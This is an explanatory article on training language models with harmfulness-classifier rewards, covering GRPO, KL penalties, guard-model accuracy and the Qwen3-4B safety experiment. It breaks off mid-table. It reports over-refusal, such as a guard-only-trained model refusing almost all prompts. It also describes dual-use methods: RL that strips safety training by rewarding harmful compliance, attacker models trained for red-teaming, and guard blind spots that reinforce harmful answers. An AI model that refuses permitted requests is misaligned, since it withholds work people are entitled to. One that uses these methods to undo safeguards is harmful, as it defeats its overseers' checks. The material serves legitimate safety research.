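# Reinforcement Learning with Harmfulness Classifiers as the Reward: Reward Design and Its Effect on Attack Success

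## The training loop and its parts

Reinforcement learning with a harmfulness classifier trains a language model to lower or raise the harmfulness score that a second model gives its writing. Developers mostly use it to make chat models safer. Security researchers use the same method to train models that attack other models, and it can also remove a model's safety training. The policy model is the model whose weights change, and the reward is the number it trains on. In the broad sense, a harmfulness classifier is any model that scores how harmful a prompt or response is.

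*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team at Alibaba trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using a loop that runs roughly as follows. The training program draws a harmful request from WildJailbreak, a public collection that includes both blunt requests and jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get a safety-trained model to answer something it would otherwise refuse. Qwen3-4B, the policy model, writes several responses, say eight, which differ because it picks its words at random from its own probabilities. A guard model, a language model trained specifically to label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, then labels each response. The reward is 1 if the guard model labels both the reasoning and the final answer "Safe", and 0 otherwise, including when it uses the in-between label "Controversial". If two responses get a 1, the program adjusts the weights slightly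 to make the wording of those two more probable and that of the other six less probable, then draws another prompt. The policy model is never shown a correct answer and learns only from its own responses.

The training loop predates its use for safety. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, fitted a reward model to 5,000 such choices, and used it to train a version of GPT-2 to write cheerful or vividly descriptive prose. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a chat assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They scored responses with a preference model, which predicts which of two responses a person would choose. Part of its data came from crowdworkers who provoked the assistant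 and marked the more harmful of two replies. By 2025 the Qwen team was using a guard model's label directly as the reward. In October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues were still working out, in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, why models so often fail to learn from a simple safe-or-unsafe reward.

### From scores to weight changes

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every candidate token. For each token in a sampled response, policy-gradient training computes the change in the weights that would make the token more likely, then multiplies that change by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the response scored than expected. The resulting update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

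Sampling responses takes a lot of compute, so it helps to make several updates from each batch, but doing this naively tends to damage the policy badly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO to address this. PPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the response was sampled, and removes the incentive to push the ratio of the two outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in a high-scoring response started at probability 0.10, there is no incentive to raise it above 0.12 until the next batch. If an update has moved the ratio the wrong way, the full correction still applies. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, training with this clipping averaged 0.82 and training without it averaged −0.39. PPO also trains another network, the value model,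 to predict the expected score. For language models, this network is typically about as large as the policy model.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the value model. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a model for mathematics, and keeps PPO's clipping, but samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and takes the group's own average as the expected score. The result is the group-relative advantage:

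```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, ..., r_G)) / std(r_1, ..., r_G)
```

Here r_i is the reward of response i. With two safe responses in eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each safe response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each unsafe one −0.58. Had only one been safe, it would have got +2.65: the rarer outcome in a group gets the harder push. In the basic version every token of a response carries the same advantage, so an answer that turns harmful only in its last sentence loses probability from the first word on. (The Qwen run used GSPO, a close relative that clips on whole responses instead of single tokens.)

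There is a catch, and it bites hard in safety training. If all eight responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether the eight were all safe or all unsafe. Chen and colleagues write p for the chance that a single response is safe, which makes the chance of a mixed group

```
1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G
```

A group of eight responses has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe ones when the probability p of a safe response is 0.5, but a 34% chance when p is 0.05 and about 8% when p is 0.01. The model therefore learns least from the prompts on which it is most reliably unsafe. In one set of preliminary runs, half of the groups contained only unsafe responses. The Qwen team discarded prompts beforehand if eight trial responses all came out the same, which saves computation but throws away the hardest prompts. *CHASE* (2026), which pits an attacking model against a defending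 one, instead adds a second stage that samples many candidates from the GRPO-trained model, keeps the best refusals, and trains on those as fixed target answers.

### The KL penalty

Left alone, the loop will find whatever text the scorer likes, including text that the scorer likes by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking: earning a high reward by exploiting errors in the scorer. The usual brake is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy model's probabilities away from those of a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before the training. Ziegler and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

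```
R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )
```

In this formula, x is the prompt, y the response, r the scorer's output, π the policy model's probability for the response and ρ the reference model's. If training has made a response 100 times more probable, the logarithm is 4.6 and the penalty is 4.6β. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of this logarithm over the policy model's own responses. It keeps the policy model writing text that the reward model can still score reliably, and it preserves variety and coherence.

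The effect of the KL penalty depends on its coefficient, β. Bai and colleagues set β to 0.001, and their divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1. On their reward scale, a gap of 0.1 between two responses means a predicted preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 but put the term in the training objective instead of the reward, so the two coefficients are not directly comparable. In a safety run, the penalty also has a drawback, because it discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model, whose behaviour the training is meant to change.

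When the advantages vanish, the KL penalty is one of the few terms still driving training, often together with an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. Chen and colleagues prove that if every response within the model's reach is unsafe and earns the same reward, these two terms pull the policy model towards a flattened copy of the reference. In this copy, each probability is raised to the power α, then rescaled so that they sum to one, where α is the KL weight divided by the sum of the two weights. For example, if the weights are equal, α is one half, and two unsafe answers with reference probabilities of 90% and 10% move to 75% and 25%. The model is as unsafe as before, but its unsafe answers are more varied. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern on difficult prompts in their experiments.

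### Attack success and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce a response the judge finds harmful. The judge is the classifier that scores responses in an evaluation, and it may or may not be the one that supplied the reward. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that the rate depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. In one published comparison, one attack got 392 tries per request and the other got one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try succeeds about 98% of the time if the attacker may try 392 times. They also sent 160 requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampled 50 responses to each at a very random setting, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

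The judge's mistakes matter as well. If α now stands for the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is

```
(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α))
```

Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other. A before-and-after comparison of one training run can hold the prompts and the number of tries fixed, but it cannot fully rule out differences in judge error, because training changes how the responses read, and the judge's error rates may change as a result.

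Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model should have answered. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which sounds alarming but is only about stopping a program. The test suite *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. An attack can fail without a refusal, because a model can also answer a harmful prompt harmlessly, for instance by explaining the danger. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore sort responses into refusals, safe answers and unsafe answers. They measure over-refusal only on benign prompts and harmful compliance only on toxic prompts.

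A toy example shows why both numbers are necessary. Four models each receive ten harmful and ten benign prompts, and any answer to a harmful prompt counts as a successful attack.

| Imaginary model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Refusals in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Answers everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses on a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 10 |
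| Tells most cases apart | 10% | 10% | 10 |

Judged only by attack success, the best model in the table is a useless one, and judged only by over-refusal, it is the one with no safeguards. The overall refusal rate doesn't identify the only good model either, because a model that refuses at random has the same rate.

Across 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it complied harmfully with toxic ones, so safer models were not consistently less helpful. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts near the border of harm, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B had rates of 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata-7B did badly on both measures, with 40.70% and 11.70%, and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, with 0.80% and 0.16%.

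A single training run can still sharply increase over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. When Chen and colleagues applied GRPO to an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, harmful responses on WildJailbreak fell from 49.7% to 12.4%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 25.6%. With Qwen3-4B, over-refusal stayed at 0.8%, and harmful responses fell only from 43.0% to 34.5%.

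### Who gets the reward

A harmfulness score can serve as the reward in three places. The most common is the defender, the model that must answer adversarial prompts safely. The Anthropic assistant and the model in the Qwen run are both defenders, so they get a higher reward for harmless output.

The score can also train an attacker, a model that writes the adversarial prompts. The purpose is usually red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures before others do. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions, passed them to a chatbot, and ran a classifier on the chatbot's replies. The question-writer received a higher reward when the classifier rated the reply as more offensive. The classifier therefore scores the target's text, while the attacker is the model being trained. *Active Attacks*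 (2025) describes the same loop with a toxicity classifier and a target whose weights do not change. In self-play, both the attacker and the defender learn.

Finally, one can reward a model for its own harmful compliance. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI did this as a risk test before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals of such prompts fell to nearly 0%, while scores on a general science benchmark stayed intact. OpenAI did not release the resulting weights. Anyone with open weights and enough computing power could attempt the same, so *Token Buncher* (2025) treats such training as a threat that developers should defend against before release.

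These uses differ in three choices, which a designer can make independently. The first is the reward sign, which determines whether harmless or harmful output earns more. Under GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward, swapping the two values exactly negates every advantage, so a loop that trains a model to be safe would train it just as strongly to be harmful. Ziegler and colleagues flipped a sign by accident in 2019. The second choice is the scorer. The loop needs only a number, so the scorer can be a guard model, a preference model or a general chat model with grading instructions. Perez and colleagues point out that a few lines of code that check a reply for a social security number would also work.

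The last part is the choice of prompts, which determines the situations in which the policy model can receive a reward. If all the prompts are harmful and any safe response gets a reward of 1, a one-line refusal scores as high as the most careful answer.

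## How harmfulness is scored

Every harmfulness score is based on earlier judgements by people or models. A preference model is trained on comparisons between pairs of responses, made either by people or by a language model following written principles. A guard model is trained on a large collection of texts labelled safe or unsafe.

### Learning from comparisons

The crowdworkers who marked the more harmful of two replies for Bai and colleagues had no written definition of harm and went by intuition. Each conversation carried on from the reply they had picked, and the first round produced about 42,000 comparisons. The preference model, which outputs a single number, then learned to give a higher score to the reply that the worker had passed over. A difference in scores translates into a predicted probability:

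```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))
```

If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the model predicts that people would prefer A 73% of the time. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores. Adding five to every score would change none of them, so no particular score marks the point at which a reply becomes harmful. This is not a problem for GRPO, which only compares responses to the same prompt, but a designer who wants a pass/fail threshold has to find one some other way.

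The comparisons were noisy. On a sample of about 320, covering helpfulness as well as harm, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The preference model was also less accurate when both replies scored highly. This is a problem for a reward because training moves the policy model towards high-scoring replies.

*Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic published later in 2022, replaced the crowdworkers with a language model for harmlessness comparisons. The assistant writes two responses to a provocative prompt. A second model, the feedback model, is given the prompt, both responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and answers a multiple-choice question about which response is less harmful. The training data records the probabilities of the two answers instead of the chosen letter, so if the feedback model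 assigns A a probability of 80%, the target is 0.8. Anthropic generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, combined them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a preference model on both sets. The reinforcement learning then proceeded as before.

Keeping the probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. But when the feedback model reasoned in writing before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1 anyway, and the assistant trained on those labels tended towards extreme responses. Anthropic therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. By the formula above, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.4, and a 99% preference to a gap of 4.6.

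The main advantage of AI feedback is that a short set of written principles defines harm, and people can read and edit it. When the assistant became preachy, the researchers rewrote some principles to disfavour accusatory responses, and its behaviour seemed to improve. If they had relied on crowdworkers, they would have had to collect new data to make this change.

### How a guard model is built

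A guard model judges one text at a time. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, credit Meta's Llama Guard with the basic design, in which a single language model reads a list of risk categories and either a prompt or a response, then writes a label. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard from 2024, added a separate output for whether a response is a refusal.

Qwen3Guard, from October 2025, follows this design. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a training set of over 1.19 million samples, 59% of them responses and the rest prompts, with somewhat more Chinese than English. The Qwen team wrote example prompts for each category of harm and used language models to produce variations. They paired unsafe prompts with similar harmless ones, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make"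 as a sign of harm. Safety-trained models rarely write harmful responses, so the team took those from base models, which have had no safety training. Several Qwen models then voted on labels for the unlabelled samples, so Qwen3Guard's judgements are based largely on those of other Qwen models. The voted labels scored above 0.9 on F1, a measure of accuracy explained below, when compared with a small set labelled by people.

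Clear examples of its third label, "Controversial", were scarce, so the team used disagreement between models to find them. They split the data into two halves. On each half they trained some models to be strict and others to be lenient by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then ran these models on the other half. They labelled a sample "Controversial" when the strict and lenient verdicts conflicted. The label therefore marks texts on which a modest change in the training mix flips the verdict, and it measures disagreement more than medium harm. Finally, a larger model helped to correct labelling errors.

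Qwen3Guard takes as input a fixed set of instructions, the safety policy with its categories, and the conversation. It outputs a safety label, a category and, for responses, whether the response is a refusal. Strict mode counts "Controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The Qwen team's own reward was in effect strict mode, because it gave "Controversial" a reward of 0.

Refusals are easier to recognise than harm. In detecting refusals, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 94.6 on XSTest and 90.2 on WildGuardTest, which includes jailbreak prompts, compared with 93.3 and 88.6 for WildGuard. Qwen3Guard found 98.4% of the refusals in WildGuardTest, but about one in six of the responses it marked as refusals were not refusals. A reward that used it to penalise refusals would penalise those responses too.

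### What an F1 of 84 means for a reward

Recall is the share of harmful texts that a guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. F1 is their harmonic mean, so a guard with 84% on both has an F1 of 84. The Qwen team's tests on English responses gave these F1 scores:

| Guard | SafeRLHF | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Reasoning test | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
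| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 45.2 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 42.5 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 64.2 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 70.5 | 92.1 | 78.9 | 84.0 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 64.2 | 93.7 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 82.4 |

The team's headline average of 83.9 uses whichever mode did better on each test set, but a training run has to use a single mode. The 4-billion-parameter version, which supplied the reward in the Qwen run, also averages 83.6 in strict mode.

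Llama Guard scores low largely because it misses harmful responses. In tests reported in *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught only 53.6% of harmful responses and Llama Guard 4 only 52.5%. If either were used as a 0-or-1 safety reward on similar text, it would give the full reward to almost half of the harmful responses.

Lenin and colleagues report error rates for their guard, HaloGuard 2.0. It scores in Qwen3Guard's range, averaging 83.6 on six of the same seven test sets. Over all 12,347 responses, it misses 19.5% of the harmful ones and flags 14.3% of the safe ones.

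Those error rates can cause GRPO to reinforce harmful responses. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are harmful. A perfect scorer gives each one a zero, so the model learns nothing from them. A guard that misses 19.5% of harmful responses, independently each time, passes at least one of the eight 82% of the time and exactly one 34% of the time. When exactly one passes, that harmful response gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Real misses on a single prompt tend to occur together, so 82% is too high, but training can still reinforce the harmful responses that the guard misses.

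False alarms become the larger problem as training succeeds. If half of the responses are harmful, about 15% of the guard's flags are false alarms. If only a tenth are harmful and the guard's error rates stay the same, 62% of its flags are false alarms, and its F1 drops from 83 to 52. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3Guard was right 91% of the time on Do-Not-Answer, a test set with few harmful responses, but had an F1 of 42. A policy model that is already fairly safe would therefore get many of its zero rewards for harmless answers.

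Guards released in 2026 have not changed these figures much. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an average F1 of 84.9 for its 3-billion-parameter guard on prompts and responses in many languages, level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. On eight sets of responses, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports scores of 78.8 for Qwen3Guard in strict mode, 74.7 for WildGuard and 61.9 for Llama Guard 3. The Qwen3Guard score is lower than the one its developers reported. Using a stronger general model as the grader doesn't obviously help either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, overall accuracy was 84.8% for GPT-5, 83.4% for GPT-5.6-terra and 84.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

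According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), general models used as graders recognise explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A reward from such a grader would be less reliable for unsafe advice than for explicit harm.

Part of the apparent ceiling on classifier performance comes from the test sets. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 errors made by an intermediate version of their guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy. Two thirds were the guard's own mistakes. These shares overlap because a few errors had two causes.

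Text produced under attack is harder to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected over 6,000 human labels on the outputs of four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, one of which was just repeating the request. On average, four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than chance. People labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already classified as harmful, so the sample contained few plain refusals, which any judge gets right, and the result does not estimate everyday accuracy. The study also did not test WildGuard or Qwen3Guard. But a policy model training on jailbreak prompts produces many responses that are this difficult to grade, and the scorer has to distinguish the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

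### Whose policy the labels follow

Two guards can both work as intended and still disagree, because their makers define harm differently. The Qwen policy counts insults and offensive language as harm, while the HaloGuard policy treats a rude response as safe if it gives no help with anything harmful. A model trained against the Qwen guard could therefore lose reward for an insult that HaloGuard would rate safe.

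The gap is widest on politics. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports results on an in-house Chinese test set of politically sensitive topics. On responses, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 90.4 in strict mode, while WildGuard has 17.7. Qwen3Guard's developers built the test, and their policy covers false claims about governments, historical events and public figures, so WildGuard's score mostly reflects how much its policy differs from Qwen3Guard's.

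Public benchmarks differ in the same way. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes show this with a single model, because only the treatment of "Controversial" changes between them. On the prompts in Aegis, which has a strict policy, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation dataset, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. WildGuard, which has no such modes, scores 89.4 on Aegis and 72.1 on the OpenAI dataset, where the Qwen team found it too restrictive.

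The same problem appears in a milder form for responses. With the same thresholds on both datasets, HaloGuard 2.0 flags 27.0% of the safe responses in Aegis 2.0 and misses 7.9% of the harmful ones. On WildGuardTest, it flags 4.9% of the safe responses and misses 30.1% of the harmful ones. The guard is therefore too strict by Aegis 2.0's labels and too lax by WildGuardTest's. Harder text in WildGuardTest may explain some of the difference, but no single threshold would suit both datasets.

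The Qwen team has a plausible explanation for why prompts cause more disagreement than responses. Some dataset makers allow a borderline prompt because the response may turn out harmless, while others prefer to block it. A reward based on the response avoids much of this disagreement.

Newer guard models take the policy as an input. *Shieldstral* describes a model that reads a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence, together with an instruction on how strict to be. The strictness instruction varied with the training dataset, so the model learned from conflicting labels to adjust its threshold. On a test with separately designed categories, it reached an F1 of 91.3, compared with 94.1 for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which reasons before answering. Developers designing a reward can again change what counts as harm by editing a sentence, as they could with Constitutional AI's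 principles.

### What the scorer reads

The simplest scorer takes only the response as input. This is enough for content that is harmful in any context, such as a leaked social security number, but not for a reply like "Sure, here is the recipe", whose harmfulness depends on what the user asked for. Guard models that score responses therefore usually take the prompt as input too.

A guard that sees the prompt can learn to judge it instead of the response. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 matched pairs, each with one prompt, a safe response and a response that turns harmful partway through. The first version of their guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response. A guard that was judging the responses would sometimes make that mistake, so they concluded that theirs was judging the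 prompt. This happened because 98% of the harmful responses in the training data were harmful from the first word, so the guard seldom needed the rest of the response. They then trained it further on 106,043 responses, which included safe and harmful answers to the same prompts, and averaged the old and new weights. The average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

HaloGuard 2.0 scores a response word by word as it is generated. Its developers consider the shortcut of judging only the prompt specific to guards of this kind. A scorer that took this shortcut would be useless as a GRPO reward, because it would give every response in a group the same reward and leave the policy no differences to learn from.

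Models that reason before answering add a third text to score. To test how well classifiers handle it, the Qwen team gave prompts from the BeaverTails dataset to several reasoning models and had people label the reasoning and the responses. On this test, listed in the table as the reasoning test, Qwen3Guard scores 84.0 and no version of Llama Guard or WildGuard scores above 72.0. Reasoning is long and informal, and a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it. Lenin and colleagues left reasoning out for now because, they said, it needs its own training data. Scoring the reasoning can catch dangerous details that the final answer omits, but if the reward requires "Safe" on both the reasoning and the answer, each response has a second chance of being flagged by mistake.

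### Labels, probabilities and grades

A 0-or-1 label gives the optimiser very little information, because a full set of harmful instructions and a vague, half-hearted answer both get 0.

A probability can separate them. *Shieldstral* computes one from the raw scores z that the model gives to the words "yes" and "no" as answers to the question about harm:

```
s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))
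```

With 1 − s as the reward, eight harmful responses get eight slightly different rewards, which gives GRPO a signal to train on. That signal may not be worth much, because the group-relative advantage divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale. If seven responses have a reward of 0.02 and one has 0.03, that one gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1 and the others 0, even though the 0.01 difference may be pure noise.

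A probability of harm also measures confidence, not severity. A guard can assign a 99% probability to a mild insult and 60% to subtly dangerous advice. The probabilities can also be inaccurate as measures of confidence. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was the best of the guards compared at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, scoring 94.06 on a measure that covers all possible thresholds. But it and WildGuard did worse than the paper's own guard on measures of how accurate the probabilities were. A reward that depends only on the order of responses would make better use of Qwen3Guard's scores than one that uses their exact values.

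Graded scales are meant to measure severity. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used five levels: outright refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations and full compliance. Responses at the third level or above counted as harmful. This scale measures willingness to comply, so confident instructions that would never work can still get a 5. Anthropic had earlier trained a model to predict a 0-to-4 rating of how successfully a crowdworker had drawn out harmful responses. *Constitutional AI* used that model only for evaluation and warned that workers might apply the scale differently.

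Using a graded harmfulness score as the reward lets a model that always complies improve in steps. If seven responses are at level 5 and one is at level 4, the level 4 response gets the full advantage of +2.65, so the policy model first learns to add a disclaimer to its harmful answer.

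## Rewarding safety alone, and why it teaches refusal

A 0-or-1 safety reward gives a refusal and a careful harmless answer the same score, so the rest of the training loop determines which one the policy model learns to write. A short calculation shows what a perfect optimiser would produce under a KL penalty, and the Qwen team's experiment on Qwen3-4B shows how far real training can depart from that result.

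### The ideal result

For a single prompt x, training with a KL penalty looks for the response probabilities π that maximise

```
Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y)  −  β · Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )
```

Both sums run over all possible responses y. The first is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model ρ. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total, so r − β · log(π/ρ) must have the same value for every response. Solving for π gives

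```
π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new probability of a response is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). *EXACT* (2026) gives the full proof and shows that the maximum is unique. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule: the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence that updates it.

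Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one, and β is 0.5. The weight of every safe response is then multiplied by e², about 7.4, while the weight of harmful responses stays the same. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 10% of the time, the harmful weight stays at 0.10 and the safe weight grows from 0.90 to 6.65, so the harmful share drops to 0.10/6.75, or about 1.5%. For an attack prompt that draws a harmful answer 90% of the time, the harmful weight stays at 0.90 and the safe weight grows from 0.10 to only 0.74, so the harmful share is still about 55%.

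| Harmful before training | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 11.9% | 1.8% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 54.9% | 14.2% | 0.04% |
| 99% | 93.1% | 64.5% | 0.4% |

### What the formula implies about attacks

With β at 0.5, training divides the odds of a harmful answer by 7.4 on every prompt. The odds on the attack prompt therefore remain 81 times those on the milder prompt. A jailbreak prompt works by making harmful text more probable under the reference model. Training makes every such attack less successful, but a stronger attack still succeeds more often than a weaker one.

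A β of 0.5 is high, though. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. With that value and the same raw rewards, the factor would be e²⁵, about 72 billion, and harmful answers would almost disappear from every row of the table. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several works that report better performance without it.

Group-relative advantages change the calculation too, because they divide reward differences by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the ideal result of GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards, solved afresh in each round:

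```
odds of harm after the round = odds of harm in the reference model · exp( −1 / (β·σ) )
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the previous round's policy. For the attack prompt, σ starts at 0.3, so with β still at 0.5 the factor is about 1/786. The harmful share falls from 90% to about 1.1% in one round and to nearly zero in the next. The 55% figure therefore applies to training on raw rewards with a heavy penalty.

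Mroueh's result assumes no clipping, an exact solution in every round and a known success rate for each prompt, but real training has to estimate that rate from a few samples. Under those assumptions, GRPO would almost immediately teach the model to answer safely a prompt that draws harmful answers 99.9% of the time. In real training, only 0.8% of groups of eight samples for that prompt would contain a safe response to reinforce. If an attack still works after training with a small penalty, it is probably because the model never sampled a safe response to such prompts, the scorer passed harmful responses, or the attack is unlike anything in the training set, rather than because the penalty was small.

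Real training also departs from the formula, which treats each prompt separately. All prompts share one set of weights, so an update on one prompt changes the responses to others. Without this spillover, safety training would be useless on prompts the model had not trained on. The spillover is also the main way that refusals can spread to harmless requests.

The formula itself does not favor refusals over harmless answers. On a benign prompt where every response is safe, all responses earn the same reward, so their probabilities do not change. On a harmful prompt, the probabilities of refusals and harmless answers grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy becomes the reference model with its harmful responses filtered out. It would refuse more often than the reference model, but only because the probability of the removed responses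 is split between refusals and harmless answers in their old proportions.

That changes when β is exactly 0, because the objective then makes no reference to the original model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A policy that refuses every harmful prompt and one that answers each one harmlessly score equally well under this objective, and the details of the training determine which one emerges.

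### The Qwen3-4B experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares the results of training Qwen3-4B with two rewards. The guard-only reward is the 1-or-0 rule described earlier. The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing.

All the training prompts were harmful requests from WildJailbreak. Qwen3-4B can reason before it answers (thinking mode) or answer directly (non-thinking mode), and the team wanted it to be safe in both modes. After the filtering described earlier, 13,700 training samples remained for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

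For testing they used WildJailbreak's separate evaluation set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. Qwen3Guard had supplied the reward, so they left it out of the final scoring. WildGuard and a much larger general model, Qwen3-235B, judged safety, and WildGuard also identified refusals. All figures are percentages:

| Mode | Training | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals (WildGuard) |
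|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | None | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Non-thinking | Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 |
| Thinking | None | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 |
| Thinking | Hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 |

The guard-only model is almost perfectly safe by either judge because it refuses nearly everything in the test. Filtering out harmful responses would have produced far fewer refusals than the measured 96.6%. Before training, in the non-thinking mode, WildGuard rated 64.7% of responses safe and 12.9% refusals. Removing the harmful responses would therefore have left a refusal rate of very roughly 20%, or somewhat more if refusals made up a larger share of the safe responses on the most dangerous prompts.

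### Which prompts the refusal rate covers

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* does not specify whether the refusal rate covers the harmful prompts, the benign ones or both. This matters because only refusals of benign prompts count as over-refusal.

The 5.3% and 96.6% figures do not describe the 210 benign prompts alone, unless the team sampled several responses to each. With one response per prompt, the nearest possible rates are 5.2% and 5.7% for the first figure, and 96.2% and 96.7% for the second.

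If the rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model refused about 2,134 of them in the non-thinking mode. At most 2,000 of those refusals were of harmful prompts, so the model refused at least 134 of the 210 benign ones. If the rate covers only the harmful prompts, it doesn't measure over-refusal. The hybrid model's 5.3% is equally hard to interpret. Out of 2,210 responses, it would mean about 117 refusals, but the published figures don't show how many of those were refusals of benign prompts.

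The capability tests give some indirect evidence. Arena-Hard v2 measures how often a model's answers to open-ended requests win a comparison. AIME 2025 is a math contest, LiveCodeBench v6 tests programming, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

| Mode | Training | Arena-Hard v2 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking | None | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
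| Non-thinking | Guard-only | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Non-thinking | Hybrid | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking | None | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Thinking | Guard-only | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
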